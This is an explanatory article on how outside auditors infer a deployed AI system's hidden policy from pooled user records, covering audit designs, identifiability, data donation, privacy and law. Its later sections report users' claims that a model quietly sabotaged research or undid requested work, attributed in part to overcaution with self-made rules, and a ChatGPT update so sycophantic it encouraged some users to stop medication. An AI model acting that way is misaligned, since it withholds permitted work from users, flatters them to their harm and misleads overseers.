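# Inferring a deployed AI system's hidden policy from pooled user observations

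## What outsiders can observe and what they try to infer

Companies use AI systems to answer questions, rank posts, set prices and workers' pay, and choose who sees an advertisement. They seldom publish the rules these systems follow. Outside researchers, journalists and users see only the results, and each sees very few of them. So they pool records from many users and try to infer the rules from these combined results. This is a branch of algorithm auditing, the systematic testing of automated systems for harmful or undisclosed behavior.

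The problem is older than machine learning. In the 1960s American Airlines launched SABRE, a reservation system that came to show travel agents flights from many airlines. The airline's staff learned that people tended to pick the first flight listed. According to *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), agents and competitors then noticed that the top flight was often an American one that was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Antitrust investigations followed, and the airline's president told Congress that favoring its own flights was the competitive reason for having built the system. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board required reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

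Travel agents detected SABRE's bias by looking at their own screens. That method works badly on a personalized system, where every user's screen differs. Sandvig and colleagues argue that individual trial and error is unlikely to give a broad picture of how such a system treats its users.

### The system and its policy

Users almost always interact with a deployed system, which combines a model with a system prompt (standing instructions from the company that the user does not see), filters, ranking code, settings and often a router that chooses which of several models will answer. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that a failure may come from any of these parts or from the way they fit together. Social media platforms also combine several algorithms. YouTube, for example, uses one to moderate videos and another to recommend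 them (Ada Lovelace Institute, *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms*, 2021).

A finding about a deployed AI system may not apply to the model inside it. In June 2026, for example, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic, the two share one underlying model, and the difference is that Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers screen each request. If a request concerns hacking, or most topics in biology and chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. But an outsider who collected Fable 5's answers to biology questions and ignored the notices would mostly have collected answers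 from Opus 4.8. An outsider who compared Fable 5 with Mythos 5 on hacking tasks would have found a large difference between two products with the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

The object that outsiders are after is the system's policy, the mapping from everything the system receives to what it does. In symbols:

π(y | x, u, h, c, t)

This is the probability that the system produces output y, given five things:

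- x, the input: a prompt, a search, a request for a ride;
- u, the user's attributes as the system has them: age, location, device, and whatever the company has guessed;
- h, the user's history with the system;
- c, the hidden context: system prompt, filters, router, and the experiment arm, meaning the version of the product that a company's internal test has assigned to this user;
- t, the time.

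The policy is a probability because many systems are partly random, so the same request can bring different answers a minute apart. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes a social media feed in nearly the same way, as an unknown mapping from a user's visible attributes and past interactions to a probability distribution over posts. A description of a chatbot also needs x. The notation includes c and t as a reminder that outsiders usually cannot hold them constant.

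Outsiders nearly always have black-box access, meaning they see a system's inputs and outputs but not its weights or code. Vadlamani and colleagues place external researchers and ordinary users in this category. Trusted third-party auditors get partial access, regulators get partial or full access, and only the company's own teams routinely see everything. Morosini and colleagues define black-box access as the ability to try a set of inputs and observe the outputs. Records pooled from ordinary use provide less than this, because the users chose the inputs for their own reasons.

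### What one user sees and what a pool adds

A single user knows x and y exactly and can read t off the clock. Users know their own age and phone but not which of these facts the company holds, and they rarely remember their history in any detail. They cannot see c at all. A bigger problem is that u never varies for a single user, so a 55-year-old cannot find out what the system would show them if they were 25.

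Sandvig and colleagues describe how some YouTube uploaders in 2012 put their cleavage in the thumbnail and marked their videos as "responses" to popular topical clips, so that the site would recommend them to people who had just watched the news. A viewer who got one such recommendation learned almost nothing from it, because a single recommendation can have many causes. It was worth knowing whether the site recommended these videos to everyone interested in politics, but no single viewer could find that out.

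Pooling lets u, h and t vary, and it can also expose traces of c. Suppose a shop shows half its accounts a price of $10 and the other half $12. A customer who sees one price has no reason to suspect the other, but the pool shows both. If customers then reload the page several times and each account keeps its own price, something attached to the account determines the price. If an account's price changes between reloads, the system is drawing a new price each time. The pool cannot show whether the shop assigned accounts to the two prices at random or by some attribute that nobody recorded.

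Put generally, outsiders who cannot see c observe the policy averaged over it:

p(y | x, u, h, t) = Σ P(c | x, u, h, t) × π(y | x, u, h, c, t), summed over all hidden contexts c.

A rare hidden context barely affects such an average. In the system card for Fable 5, the long technical document released with it, Anthropic disclosed safeguards that made the system less useful to people building frontier language models. The company wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Outsiders learned of them through this disclosure, which the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) drew attention to. The methods included rewriting the prompt, steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity while it runs) and light additional fine-tuning. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. A random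 pool of 1,000 organizations would therefore include, on average, fewer than one affected organization.

Users have sometimes discovered that a system uses a router, but that is far from knowing the router's rule. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router in ChatGPT that moved sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the router switched models message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT otherwise gave no notice of the switch, but users had still identified a variant labeled "gpt-5-chat-safety". A month earlier Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist whose laboratory studies routing, had told Fortune (2025) that he believed GPT-5's router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, though he could not confirm it.

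### Four questions, from easier to harder

A tendency is how often the system does something, measured as the share of interactions in a stated population in which the behavior occurs. For example, "fewer than 5% of sessions" is a tendency whose population is all Fable 5 sessions in the early data. The figure would have been far higher among biologists, so a tendency means little without its population. The people who volunteer their records are seldom the population of interest, which creates selection bias, a problem with its own remedies.

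Asking whether the behavior differs between groups, or between kinds of input, takes two tendencies and a reason to think them comparable. Morosini and colleagues set out the difficulty exactly. Let Y be some measured outcome, such as the share of toxic posts in a feed, let s₁ and s₀ be two values of an attribute the platform can see, such as age 55 and age 25, and let b be the way a user behaves. An auditor who wants the platform's response to age alone wants

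E[Y | s₁, b] − E[Y | s₀, b],

with the same behavior on both sides. Comparing real 55-year-olds with real 25-year-olds gives

E[Y | s₁, b₁] − E[Y | s₀, b₀]

instead, because the two groups also click on different things. The second quantity is a perfectly good description of what older and younger people receive. It just leaves open how much of the difference is the platform's doing.

Research on advertising shows how long it can take to get from what outsiders observe to what they want to infer. *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2023) traces the first evidence of biased ad delivery to 2013. A 2019 study attributed the bias to the platform's own algorithms, and a 2021 study controlled for job qualifications, so its result could be called discriminatory. In between, researchers had to rule out other explanations, such as other advertisers bidding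 more for one group, or one group using the site differently. Inside access doesn't always reveal the cause either. Twitter's own researchers found that its algorithm amplified the political right more than the left, but could not say why.

Observers also need to define "differs" before they start counting. When the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, it found unequal rates of false alarms for Black and white defendants. The developer answered that the tool was calibrated, meaning roughly that a given score implied the same risk in either group. Both claims rest on the same data, and Vadlamani and colleagues treat each as correct under its own definition of fairness.

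Detecting a change in behavior also requires a comparison, this time between two dates, and other things change between those dates too. Imagine a chatbot that refuses 20% of medical questions and 1% of all others. If medical questions grow from 10% of the traffic to 30%, the overall refusal rate rises from 2.9% to 6.7% even though the policy hasn't changed. A policy can also change before outsiders have collected enough data on it. Anthropic published its description of the invisible safeguards on June 9, 2026. By June 11, as Willison (2026) noted, it had told WIRED that it would make them visible, and the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that day refers to the earlier text as describing an "initial version". Anyone who pooled a month of Fable 5 records from that June would have mixed at least two policies.

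The full decision rule, meaning the conditions that determine which output the system gives, is the hardest thing to recover because there are so many candidates. Ten yes-or-no traits make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of user. A rule that assigns each kind either a high or a low price is one of 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, and every kind of user missing from the pool doubles the number of rules that fit the data. A user's history adds more possibilities. As Morosini and colleagues observe, the inputs to a personalized feed include every path a user might have taken through it, and earlier recommendations helped to shape that path. Auditors cannot test every possibility, so in practice they write down a few plausible rules and check which ones fit the observations.

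(The order of difficulty is rough. A sudden change that hits everyone is easier to establish than a small difference between two groups.)

### When more data does not help

A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine its value. People often confuse a lack of identifiability with having too little data.

In a hypothetical pool of 200 customers of one shop, 100 own expensive phones and live in rich postcodes, and all of them paid a high price. The other 100 own cheap phones and live in poorer postcodes, and all of them paid a low price. Four rules fit these observations perfectly. The shop could be charging more to customers who have an expensive phone, who live in a rich postcode, who meet either condition, or who meet both.

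| Kind of user | Number in the pool | Rule: expensive phone | Rule: rich postcode | Rule: both together | Rule: either one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive phone, rich postcode | 100 | high | high | high | high |
| Cheap phone, poorer postcode | 100 | low | low | low | low |
| Expensive phone, poorer postcode | 0 | high | low | low | high |
| Cheap phone, rich postcode | 0 | low | high | low | high |

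The four rules make different predictions only for kinds of users who are not in the pool. Adding another 10,000 users of the same two kinds would therefore not favor any rule over the others. A statistical test on the larger pool would show, correctly and with high confidence, that phone owners pay more, but it could not show whether the phone is the reason.

Users with only one of the two traits make it possible to tell the rules apart. If prices have no random element, one customer with an expensive phone and an address in a poorer area separates the phone rule from the postcode rule, and another with a cheap phone and an address in a richer area shows which of the four rules applies. An auditor can look for such users or set up accounts that display the missing combination. Morosini and colleagues used a version of the second method on the social network X, where AI agents operated 1,120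 accounts. Accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions but showed the platform different ages, genders or locations. Averaged over all personas, these attributes made almost no difference to the feed. Within single personas, there were about twice as many significant effects as chance would produce, but they ran in different directions, so reporting only the average would have missed them.

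Ordinary use rarely supplies the missing combinations of traits, because people's traits are correlated. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that an evaluation based on operational logs can be arbitrarily uncertain when the logs come from conditions very different from those the auditor wants to judge.

Even with the two extra customers, the auditor can distinguish only among the rules on the list. Perhaps everyone with an expensive phone also shops through the app, and the shop charges app users more. Whether the auditor can identify the rule always depends on what the pool records and which rules the auditor is willing to consider.

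### Same outputs, different mechanisms

An auditor who had unlimited data and recovered the policy completely might still not know the mechanism behind it. The shop might have a line of code that checks the phone model, or it might use a learned pricing model that never receives the phone model but infers it from the screen size. If the two mechanisms produce the same prices for every customer, they implement the same policy, and inputs and outputs can reveal nothing beyond the policy.

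In a dispute in late November 2026, Pietro Schirano, a developer who says he once worked on contract for Anthropic, wrote that Claude models "try to sabotage" machine learning research at every stage. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that many users in a Reddit thread described the same experience. The founder of a dating company complained that Claude had quietly undone filters for race and IQ that his staff had asked for. Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", meaning while the system answers users. It had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training, such as writing kernels (the low-level code that runs on AI chips). Arbus wrote that some of the other reports looked like "overcaution", in which the model sticks too rigidly to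 rules it has made for itself during a long task.

That leaves at least four explanations for a bad answer to a machine learning question: a hidden safeguard that acts on the request, a skill that training held back, a self-made rule, and a plain mistake. A good pool of observations could help rule some of them out. Plain mistakes should be about as common in equally hard programming tasks unrelated to AI, and self-made rules should matter less in short tasks than in long ones. But a hidden safeguard and a skill held back in training could produce identical answers no matter how many were collected, and the users and the company were arguing about the difference between those two. They also differ in whether the fault lies in the main model's weights. Schirano added that Claude "will admit" to a mistake when challenged, but that admission is another output and is no better evidence of the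 mechanism than the rest.

Intent is even harder to infer. Pearl thinks the November complaints differ in intent from the invisible safeguards of June, since Anthropic designed the June behavior and describes the later cases as a glitch. That may well be right, but the evidence that the June behavior was intentional is a document Anthropic published, just as the evidence for American Airlines' intentions was its president's testimony. Counting outputs did not establish intent in either case. Because Anthropic really had built something close to what users later suspected, their suspicion was a reasonable hypothesis, though the bad answers alone do not confirm it.

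### The standard types of audit

Researchers usually sort audits into five designs for studying internet platforms, which Sandvig and colleagues presented at a conference in 2014. They borrowed the idea from the audit study, a method that economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In one common form, researchers send employers pairs of equivalent résumés under names that suggest different races and count the replies. The five designs differ mainly in how much of the policy's input the auditor controls.

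| Type | What the auditor does | What the auditor sets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the code | Nothing | Companies guard their code, and its effects depend on the data it runs on |
| Survey ("noninvasive user audit") | Asks users what they saw, or collects their records | Nothing | Unreliable memory; causes hard to establish |
| Scraping audit | Sends automated requests and saves the results | x | The requests do not resemble a user's; no random assignment |
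| Sock puppet audit | Runs accounts that imitate users | x, much of u and h | The users are artificial, and the method relies on deception |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people to carry out set tasks | x, and u through the choice of people | Cost |

In their 2014 paper, Sandvig and colleagues were skeptical that reading a system's code would be enough to reveal its bad behavior. The code is unlikely to contain a line that tests for race and then discriminates, and bad behavior may appear only when the code runs on a particular set of data. Reddit had published part of its ranking algorithm, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what that part did. Some of them ended up testing it as a black box, by feeding in data and watching the results. Sandvig and colleagues judged the crowdsourced audit the most promising of the five designs, partly because paying a person to use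 a website carried less legal risk than writing a program to do it.

Later writers have kept the scheme and adjusted it. In *Auditing Algorithms* (2021), a longer overview that two of the 2014 authors joined, Metaxa, Park and colleagues stress that the content under study is dynamic, which makes it hard to study. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists six methods, adding audits through an API, a channel that a platform provides for other people's programs. It also extends the term "crowdsourced" to people who record what they see while using a platform as they normally would, for instance through a browser extension. Under the 2014 scheme, that would count as a user survey with better recording tools. For inference, the label matters less than who chose the input. If 500 people chose their own searches, differences in their results may come from what they typed, which is impossible if the auditor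 assigned them all the same search.

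## Ways to gather observations from many users

The easiest observations to collect are often the ones a company has already stored. Many services let users download their history or let another program fetch it, so a user can give researchers years of records in a few minutes. This is called data donation, a term that also covers records from browser extensions and screenshots. Every method misses some information, which limits the questions an auditor can answer with it.

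### Account exports

FairFare, a web application from Princeton University and its partners, collects the trip histories of Uber drivers. A driver links an Uber account through Argyle, a company that retrieves payroll records for gig workers. The application then downloads all past trips and adds new ones every day. In *FairFare* (2025), Calacci, Rao and colleagues describe its first use, with a drivers' union in Colorado. The union recruited 45 drivers, whose accounts supplied 76,625 rides, the oldest from January 2017, six years before the tool existed. By December 2025 FairFare had four million rides from over a thousand accounts, according to Schwarz (2025), in *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency*. (The Civic Tech Field Guide's entry on *FairFare* (2025) now lists the project as ended.)

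The union wanted to know Uber's take rate, which is its fee as a percentage of what the rider paid, excluding tips. Drivers could not easily work this out because Uber did not routinely show them the rider's price, but Argyle's data included it. To check the data, the researchers took several rides with one of them driving and another as the passenger, and the figures matched what both saw in the Uber app. The take rate averaged 30%, but drivers had guessed 55% in a survey, so their impressions would have been a poor substitute for the records. The rate fell from about 44% around 2021–22 to about 24% in 2024. These averages are slightly high because Calacci and colleagues excluded rides on which Uber lost money, for example after giving a discount.

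Exports are useful for studying tendencies and unusually good for studying past changes, but they contain only what the company kept and was willing to release. FairFare had to leave out Lyft because Lyft's records at the time did not include the rider's price.

An export is more informative when an auditor can join it to another export from the same person. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) studied how often participants in paid online studies let ChatGPT answer for them. The researchers already had the ChatGPT histories of 767 weekly users, who had donated them for an earlier study on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. They asked the same people for their Prolific records, and 425 agreed. Usable data came from 408 people and covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and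 February 2026.

Sehgal and colleagues used timestamps to match each submission with any ChatGPT messages the donor sent between starting and finishing it. They counted only submissions that lasted up to two hours and fell entirely between the donor's first and last visible ChatGPT messages, since otherwise a gap in the history would have looked like a period without ChatGPT. They found messages during 12,564 submissions. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, labeled 7,100 of these, or 1% of all submissions, as cases where ChatGPT had supplied some of the answer. On a random sample of 100 overlapping submissions, its labels matched a human coder's 88% of the time.

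By this measure, 68% of the donors had used ChatGPT on a study at least once. When the researchers asked a separate sample of Prolific workers, 11% admitted to ever having used AI on a study. All the donors used ChatGPT weekly, compared with about 63% of the survey sample, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. Classifier error may explain some of it, because one misjudged submission is enough to count a worker as a user. Still, it seems that asking people would have missed much of the behavior.

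Sehgal and colleagues used donated ChatGPT histories to measure what users did, but an auditor could use the same kind of data to study ChatGPT's policy. Prolific often gives many people the same questions, so in a larger pool some donors would have pasted identical questions into ChatGPT, and the auditor could compare the answers. The main obstacles would be missing records and participant dropout. Three-quarters of the donors also used other AI services, whose histories the study did not collect, and the ChatGPT histories did not always name the model. Of the 2,884 people who met the study's criteria, 408 (14%) were in the final dataset.

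### Browser extensions

A browser extension, a small program added to a web browser, can record what a site displays, including recommendations the user ignored. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, built the RegretsReporter extension to study YouTube. In the first version, volunteers could click a button to report a video they regretted watching. According to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 people installed the extension, and 1,662 of them filed 3,362 reports in about ten months.

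Each report contained the video's title, description and view count, the volunteer's country, and whether the volunteer had reached the video through a recommendation, a search or another route. Volunteers could add a comment and a trail of up to five pages they had visited just before. The extension also counted how many videos each volunteer watched, without recording which ones. Mozilla could therefore divide reports by videos watched, so even the roughly 35,000 people who never submitted a report contributed useful data. It found that the rate of regrets was 60% higher in countries where English is not the primary language, though people in those countries may also have been more willing to report.

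A later version recorded recommendations continuously, so it did not depend on anyone's judgment of what was worth reporting. Mozilla collected 567,880,195 recommended videos from 22,722 people, or about 25,000 each. Such a record is well suited to studying tendencies, changes and differences between inputs. It can also support experiments. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* describes a randomized experiment on YouTube's feedback controls.

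The difficulties with a browser extension are mostly in engineering, since a site redesign can break the code that reads the site. A desktop extension also misses any activity in a phone app.

### Screenshots

On a phone, a screenshot may be the only record a user can make. It shows what was on the screen but usually not the user's history or the settings, and each one takes effort to collect. The Colorado drivers had first wanted to study Uber's bonus offers, but an offer expires after 15 to 30 seconds and often arrives while the driver is on the road. Calacci and colleagues therefore judged that collecting screenshots would be too laborious and possibly dangerous. Tools can reduce the work. For example, the Shipt Calculator automated some of the collection and analysis for workers at the delivery service Shipt. But companies often dismiss screenshots as cherry-picked, and an auditor can't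 easily rebut that charge without a record of the uneventful screens.

Screenshots and public posts are better for showing that a behavior exists and suggesting what might cause it than for measuring how often it occurs. In September 2020 a Twitter user noticed that the site's automatic cropping kept showing his own face and cutting out a Black colleague's. Other users then uploaded pictures with Barack Obama at one end and Mitch McConnell at the other, and swapped their positions. The crop appeared to favor McConnell either way (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023, *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*). This ruled out position as the explanation for those pictures, but nobody knew how many people had tried the test, got an unremarkable result and posted nothing. Twitter later removed the cropping algorithm.

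### Paid panels

A panel recruits people in advance and records what they see on a schedule, whether or not anything interesting happens. The Markup, a news organization, built one called Citizen Browser to study Facebook. Its desktop application opened four Facebook pages one to three times a day, including the news feed and suggested groups, and saved the page code and a screenshot. Panelists also gave their age, gender, race, location, education and political leanings. The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Feed Viewer* (2021) reports 2,601 paid contributors between December 2020 and early March 2021.

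The Markup's tool for inspecting Facebook took eight engineers ten months to build, with another dozen or so people helping, according to *How We Built a Facebook Forensics Tool* (2021). About 95% of the people The Markup approached did not complete registration, partly because they distrusted the application and partly because it required a computer with the Chrome browser, according to *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021). Facebook also changed its code at one point, which temporarily made collection difficult, Digiday reported in *The Markup and Mozilla will track Facebook tracking its (opted-in) users*.

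A panel is well suited to comparing groups and dates. On December 16, 2020, before two Senate runoff elections, Facebook allowed political advertising in Georgia again. In the first half of the month, the election content in the feeds of The Markup's Georgia panelists came mainly from news outlets. Afterward, a third of the top domains with election content were partisan campaign sites that were buying ads. Facebook said that people always see more political content as an election approaches. The Markup could not separate that effect from the rule change, and it had only 58 panelists in the state. But since the new sites were advertisers, the rule change seems likely to be at least part of the explanation.

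Citizen Browser could show that Biden and Trump voters received different posts. But it did not track what panelists clicked, so it could not show how much of the difference came from their own behavior.

### Individual reports

With chatbots, unlike feeds, only the user knows what a conversation was for. Users of the browser extension MonitrLLM describe a ChatGPT conversation, its purpose and how it went, rate it from 1 to 5, and paste in a link to the transcript. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues report a two-week pilot in which 26 students filed 206 reports. Twelve were unusable because the link no longer worked. The six $50 gift cards raffled among the students cost about $1.50 per report, but two researchers then had to read and code every conversation.

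The average rating was 4.19, yet in 45 of the 194 usable reports the student's goal was not fully met. One student rated a long conversation 4 and noted that about 10% of the responses were inaccurate, which was not apparent from the transcript. These reports cannot be used to estimate ChatGPT's failure rate, because students chose which conversations to report. Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding a mode that also records a random share of conversations. The five fields leave out the model's version and the user's settings, so the reports would not help much to detect a change.

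Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose making this kind of reporting permanent. Each scheme would cover one named system and the people it affects, and an administrator would run it. It would have three components:

1. People report specific experiences with the system.
2. The administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves.
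3. Certain patterns in the combined reports lead the administrator to act.

This approach is modeled on the US system for reporting adverse events after vaccination. A single report of heart inflammation is only weak evidence that a vaccine caused it, so officials look for vaccines with more such reports than the normal rate would produce. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccination in individual patients. Researchers then analyzed the pooled reports and found that the added risk appeared limited to younger men.

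A catalog of AI incidents collects events involving any AI system, mostly from the news. One entry in the AI Incident Database concerns New Orleans police who used banned facial-recognition software. The entry is a useful record of police conduct, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how often the software makes mistakes. Researchers can count the entries by type of harm but can't combine them into a description of one system's behavior.

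Collecting many reports about the same company does not guarantee that anyone will act on the patterns in them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to banks, which must respond to each one. Academics have found patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from those patterns.

Social media has sometimes served as an informal way to gather observations about AI systems. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT so eager to agree that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Users posted examples, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that this fault affected almost everyone and made for funny or alarming posts. A rarer fault with less striking effects would probably have gone unnoticed. They know of no public reporting scheme for AI in mainstream use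 that meets their definition.

A developer that runs such a scheme knows when it changed the system and can fix it, but can also ignore the results or keep them quiet. An outside group has little information beyond the reports and is often short of money, though it can go to the press or the courts. In either case, reports are most useful for discovering unexpected behavior and noticing changes. They are a poor basis for estimating how often a behavior occurs, because people seldom report that nothing went wrong.

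A small minority does most of the reporting. Only about 4% of the people who installed the first RegretsReporter filed a report. The two most active volunteers filed 231 and 109 reports, and Mozilla excluded both from its analysis. The next most active filed 65. On social media, much of the activity isn't observation. Li and colleagues studied 17,984 tweets from four audits that users had started or joined, including the one of Twitter's cropping. They sorted the tweets into five roles: proposing an explanation, collecting evidence, spreading the news, supplying context and expressing outrage. Spreading the news and expressing outrage seemed especially important for getting a response from companies and governments. But an auditor who wants to infer the rule needs the tweets that contain evidence, and the total number of tweets doesn't indicate how many do.

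### Sock puppets

An auditor using a sock puppet chooses the imitation user's stated age, location and actions, and can log everything the account receives. Sock puppets are therefore the best of these methods for testing whether a system responds to one attribute, and for supplying missing combinations of traits, as the AI-run accounts on X did. They can't show how often real people encounter a behavior, because no real person has the account's history. Running the accounts also costs money and may break the platform's terms of service. Mozilla has asked lawmakers to protect researchers who do this.

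### Protecting donors and other people in their records

Removing a donor's name is rarely enough to keep them anonymous. A driver's trips show where and when the driver worked, and Uber could compare them with its own records to find out who had taken part. Calacci and colleagues therefore keep names and account numbers in a separate table with restricted access, and drivers can have their data deleted at any time. A court could still order the researchers to hand over the records, and drivers also have to trust Argyle.

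Donated records also contain information about people who did not agree to share it. A Facebook feed, for example, contains friends' names, photos and comments. The Markup wrote software that removed these from each capture before anyone looked at it, and deleted the raw files after a month. Its journalists analyzed only the redacted page code, not panelists' screenshots. Chatbot histories are harder to clean, because a user may have pasted in a colleague's email or described a friend's illness in ordinary prose. Ojewale and colleagues told students not to submit sensitive conversations and let them delete reports later. This gives people some protection, but it also removes sensitive conversations from the data, and an auditor may particularly want to study how a chatbot handles those.

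Joining two datasets can reveal things that neither reveals alone. In the Prolific study, it revealed which workers had used ChatGPT on studies that prohibited AI. The second consent form said that researchers "may also use a coded identifier to connect your responses to prior research records", but it did not mention ChatGPT histories. A university ethics board approved this, and a more explicit form might have deterred workers who had broken the rules. Even so, some donors may not have realized what they were agreeing to.

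One way to reduce these risks is to run the analysis where the data is stored. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* describes a project in which outside researchers used software called PySyft to study recommendations at LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion. PySyft let them run approved analyses on the companies' servers without seeing the underlying records. They found, for example, that the top 10% of Dailymotion videos received 75% of the recommendations.

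The results themselves can still expose someone, so the project also used differential privacy, which adds random noise to them. The standard definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's records. An analysis M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

When ε is small, the results are almost equally likely whether or not any given person took part. For a simple count with ε = 0.5, the usual method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 3. This noise hardly matters if 400 donors paid the high price, but if only four donors have an expensive phone and a poorer postcode, it can hide them almost completely. Those four donors' data may be what is needed to distinguish one pricing rule from another.

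LinkedIn and Dailymotion held the data, so the research depended on their cooperation. With donated data, a university or a union could hold the records and run other researchers' analyses on them. Some calculations can be done on the donor's computer, so the records they use don't have to leave it. For example, RegretsReporter sent Mozilla the number of videos a volunteer had watched rather than a list of them.

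### A minimum record for each observation

Auditors usually can't recover a detail that nobody saved. Seven fields cover most later uses. Each observation also needs a random donor code, so that auditors can tell whether 100 observations came from one person or from 100 people.

| Field | What to save | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date, time and time zone | Detecting changes; joining other records |
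| Version | Model name, app version, any notice of a switch | Keeping different systems apart |
| Settings | Language, subscription, memory, personalization, custom instructions | Ruling out differences the user chose |
| Input | The full prompt and earlier conversation, or the search, request or page opened | Comparing like with like |
| Output | Everything shown, in order, including refusals and errors | Measuring behaviors nobody thought of at the start |
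| User attributes | Age band, region, device, and whether the company knows each one | Comparing groups |
| Recruitment | How the donor joined, any payment, and who or what selected this interaction | Correcting for who and what is missing |

A record should mark unknown values as unknown, because a blank under "version" could mean that the app displayed no model name, that the donor did not look, or that the collection software failed.

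## What the law forbids and what it lets auditors demand

Auditors who scrape a site, run sock puppets or distribute a recording extension often break a rule, usually a clause in the company's terms of service, but users rarely break any by downloading their own history and giving it to a researcher. In the United States, the main legal question is how far a company can go to stop an auditor. European law also requires companies to hand over some information.

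### What terms of service prohibit

OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024 told users not to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" ("Output" means the system's answers). Anthropic's consumer terms of 2025 barred access "through automated or non-human means" unless the user had an API key or explicit permission. In June 2024 X's terms prohibited "crawling or scraping the Services in any form, for any purpose" without written consent, as the European Commission noted in its *Commission Decision* (2025) against the company. Facebook requires people to use their everyday name and have only one account, which rules out sock puppets.

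OpenAI and Anthropic both sell API access, so an auditor can send their models thousands of prompts without breaking these terms. But the system tested through the API is different from the consumer app. It typically lacks the app's system prompt, router and memory, which may be what the auditor wants to study.

OpenAI's 2024 terms also forbade attempts to reverse engineer the service or "discover the source code or underlying components", including its algorithms. Read broadly, that would cover any attempt to infer ChatGPT's routing rule from its answers. A court might read it as banning only the extraction of code, but a cautious university lawyer would probably not rely on that reading.

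### Computer-misuse and copyright law in the United States

An auditor who breaks a contract can lose an account or be sued for damages. For years, auditors who did so also faced some risk of prosecution. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. Prosecutors could argue that a person who ignored a website's terms had committed this crime.

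In 2016 Christian Sandvig, a coauthor of the 2014 classification of audits, and other researchers challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in court. Two of them, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, wanted to post profiles of fictitious job seekers on hiring sites to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington ruled that this would violate the sites' terms of service but not the CFAA, because otherwise each website could in effect write its own criminal law. The judge therefore dismissed the case as moot.

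The Supreme Court narrowed the law nationwide in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database that he was entitled to use, but not for that purpose. The Court held, six to three, that he had not exceeded his authorized access. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, so someone who may open a file does not commit this crime by opening it for a bad reason. By the same logic, an auditor who may view a page does not commit it by viewing the page for research. However, a footnote left open whether only technical barriers can lower the gate or whether contracts can too.

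An older case suggests more legal risk for some forms of data donation. Power Ventures ran a website that combined a person's social media accounts, and it logged in to Facebook with its users' permission. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this permission was no longer enough once Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter. An auditor whose software logs in on a donor's behalf might face the same argument. An extension that only records pages the donor has opened seems safer, since the auditor never accesses the site.

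Since 2022, the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges merely because someone broke a website's terms. The same policy protects good-faith security research, but defines it as work on security flaws, so that protection does not obviously cover a study of prices or discrimination. A later administration could also withdraw the policy.

A company can still sue for breach of contract. The data company hiQ Labs scraped public LinkedIn profiles, and in April 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that this probably did not violate the CFAA. Seven months later, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, both by scraping and through contractors who used fake profiles.

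Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act adds another risk because it forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The US Copyright Office considers exemptions every three years, and one already covers security research. In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers and security groups sought another for people who test generative AI systems for bias and other harmful behavior. The Justice Department's computer crime section supported the idea.

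The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption from section 1201, and the Librarian of Congress refused it. The Office accepted that the research was important, but found that the researchers' main problems, such as suspended accounts, came from the companies' control over their own platforms, which the exemption would not have changed. This suggests that much AI testing doesn't violate section 1201, and it means that the contract is the more serious obstacle.

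### Privacy and security objections

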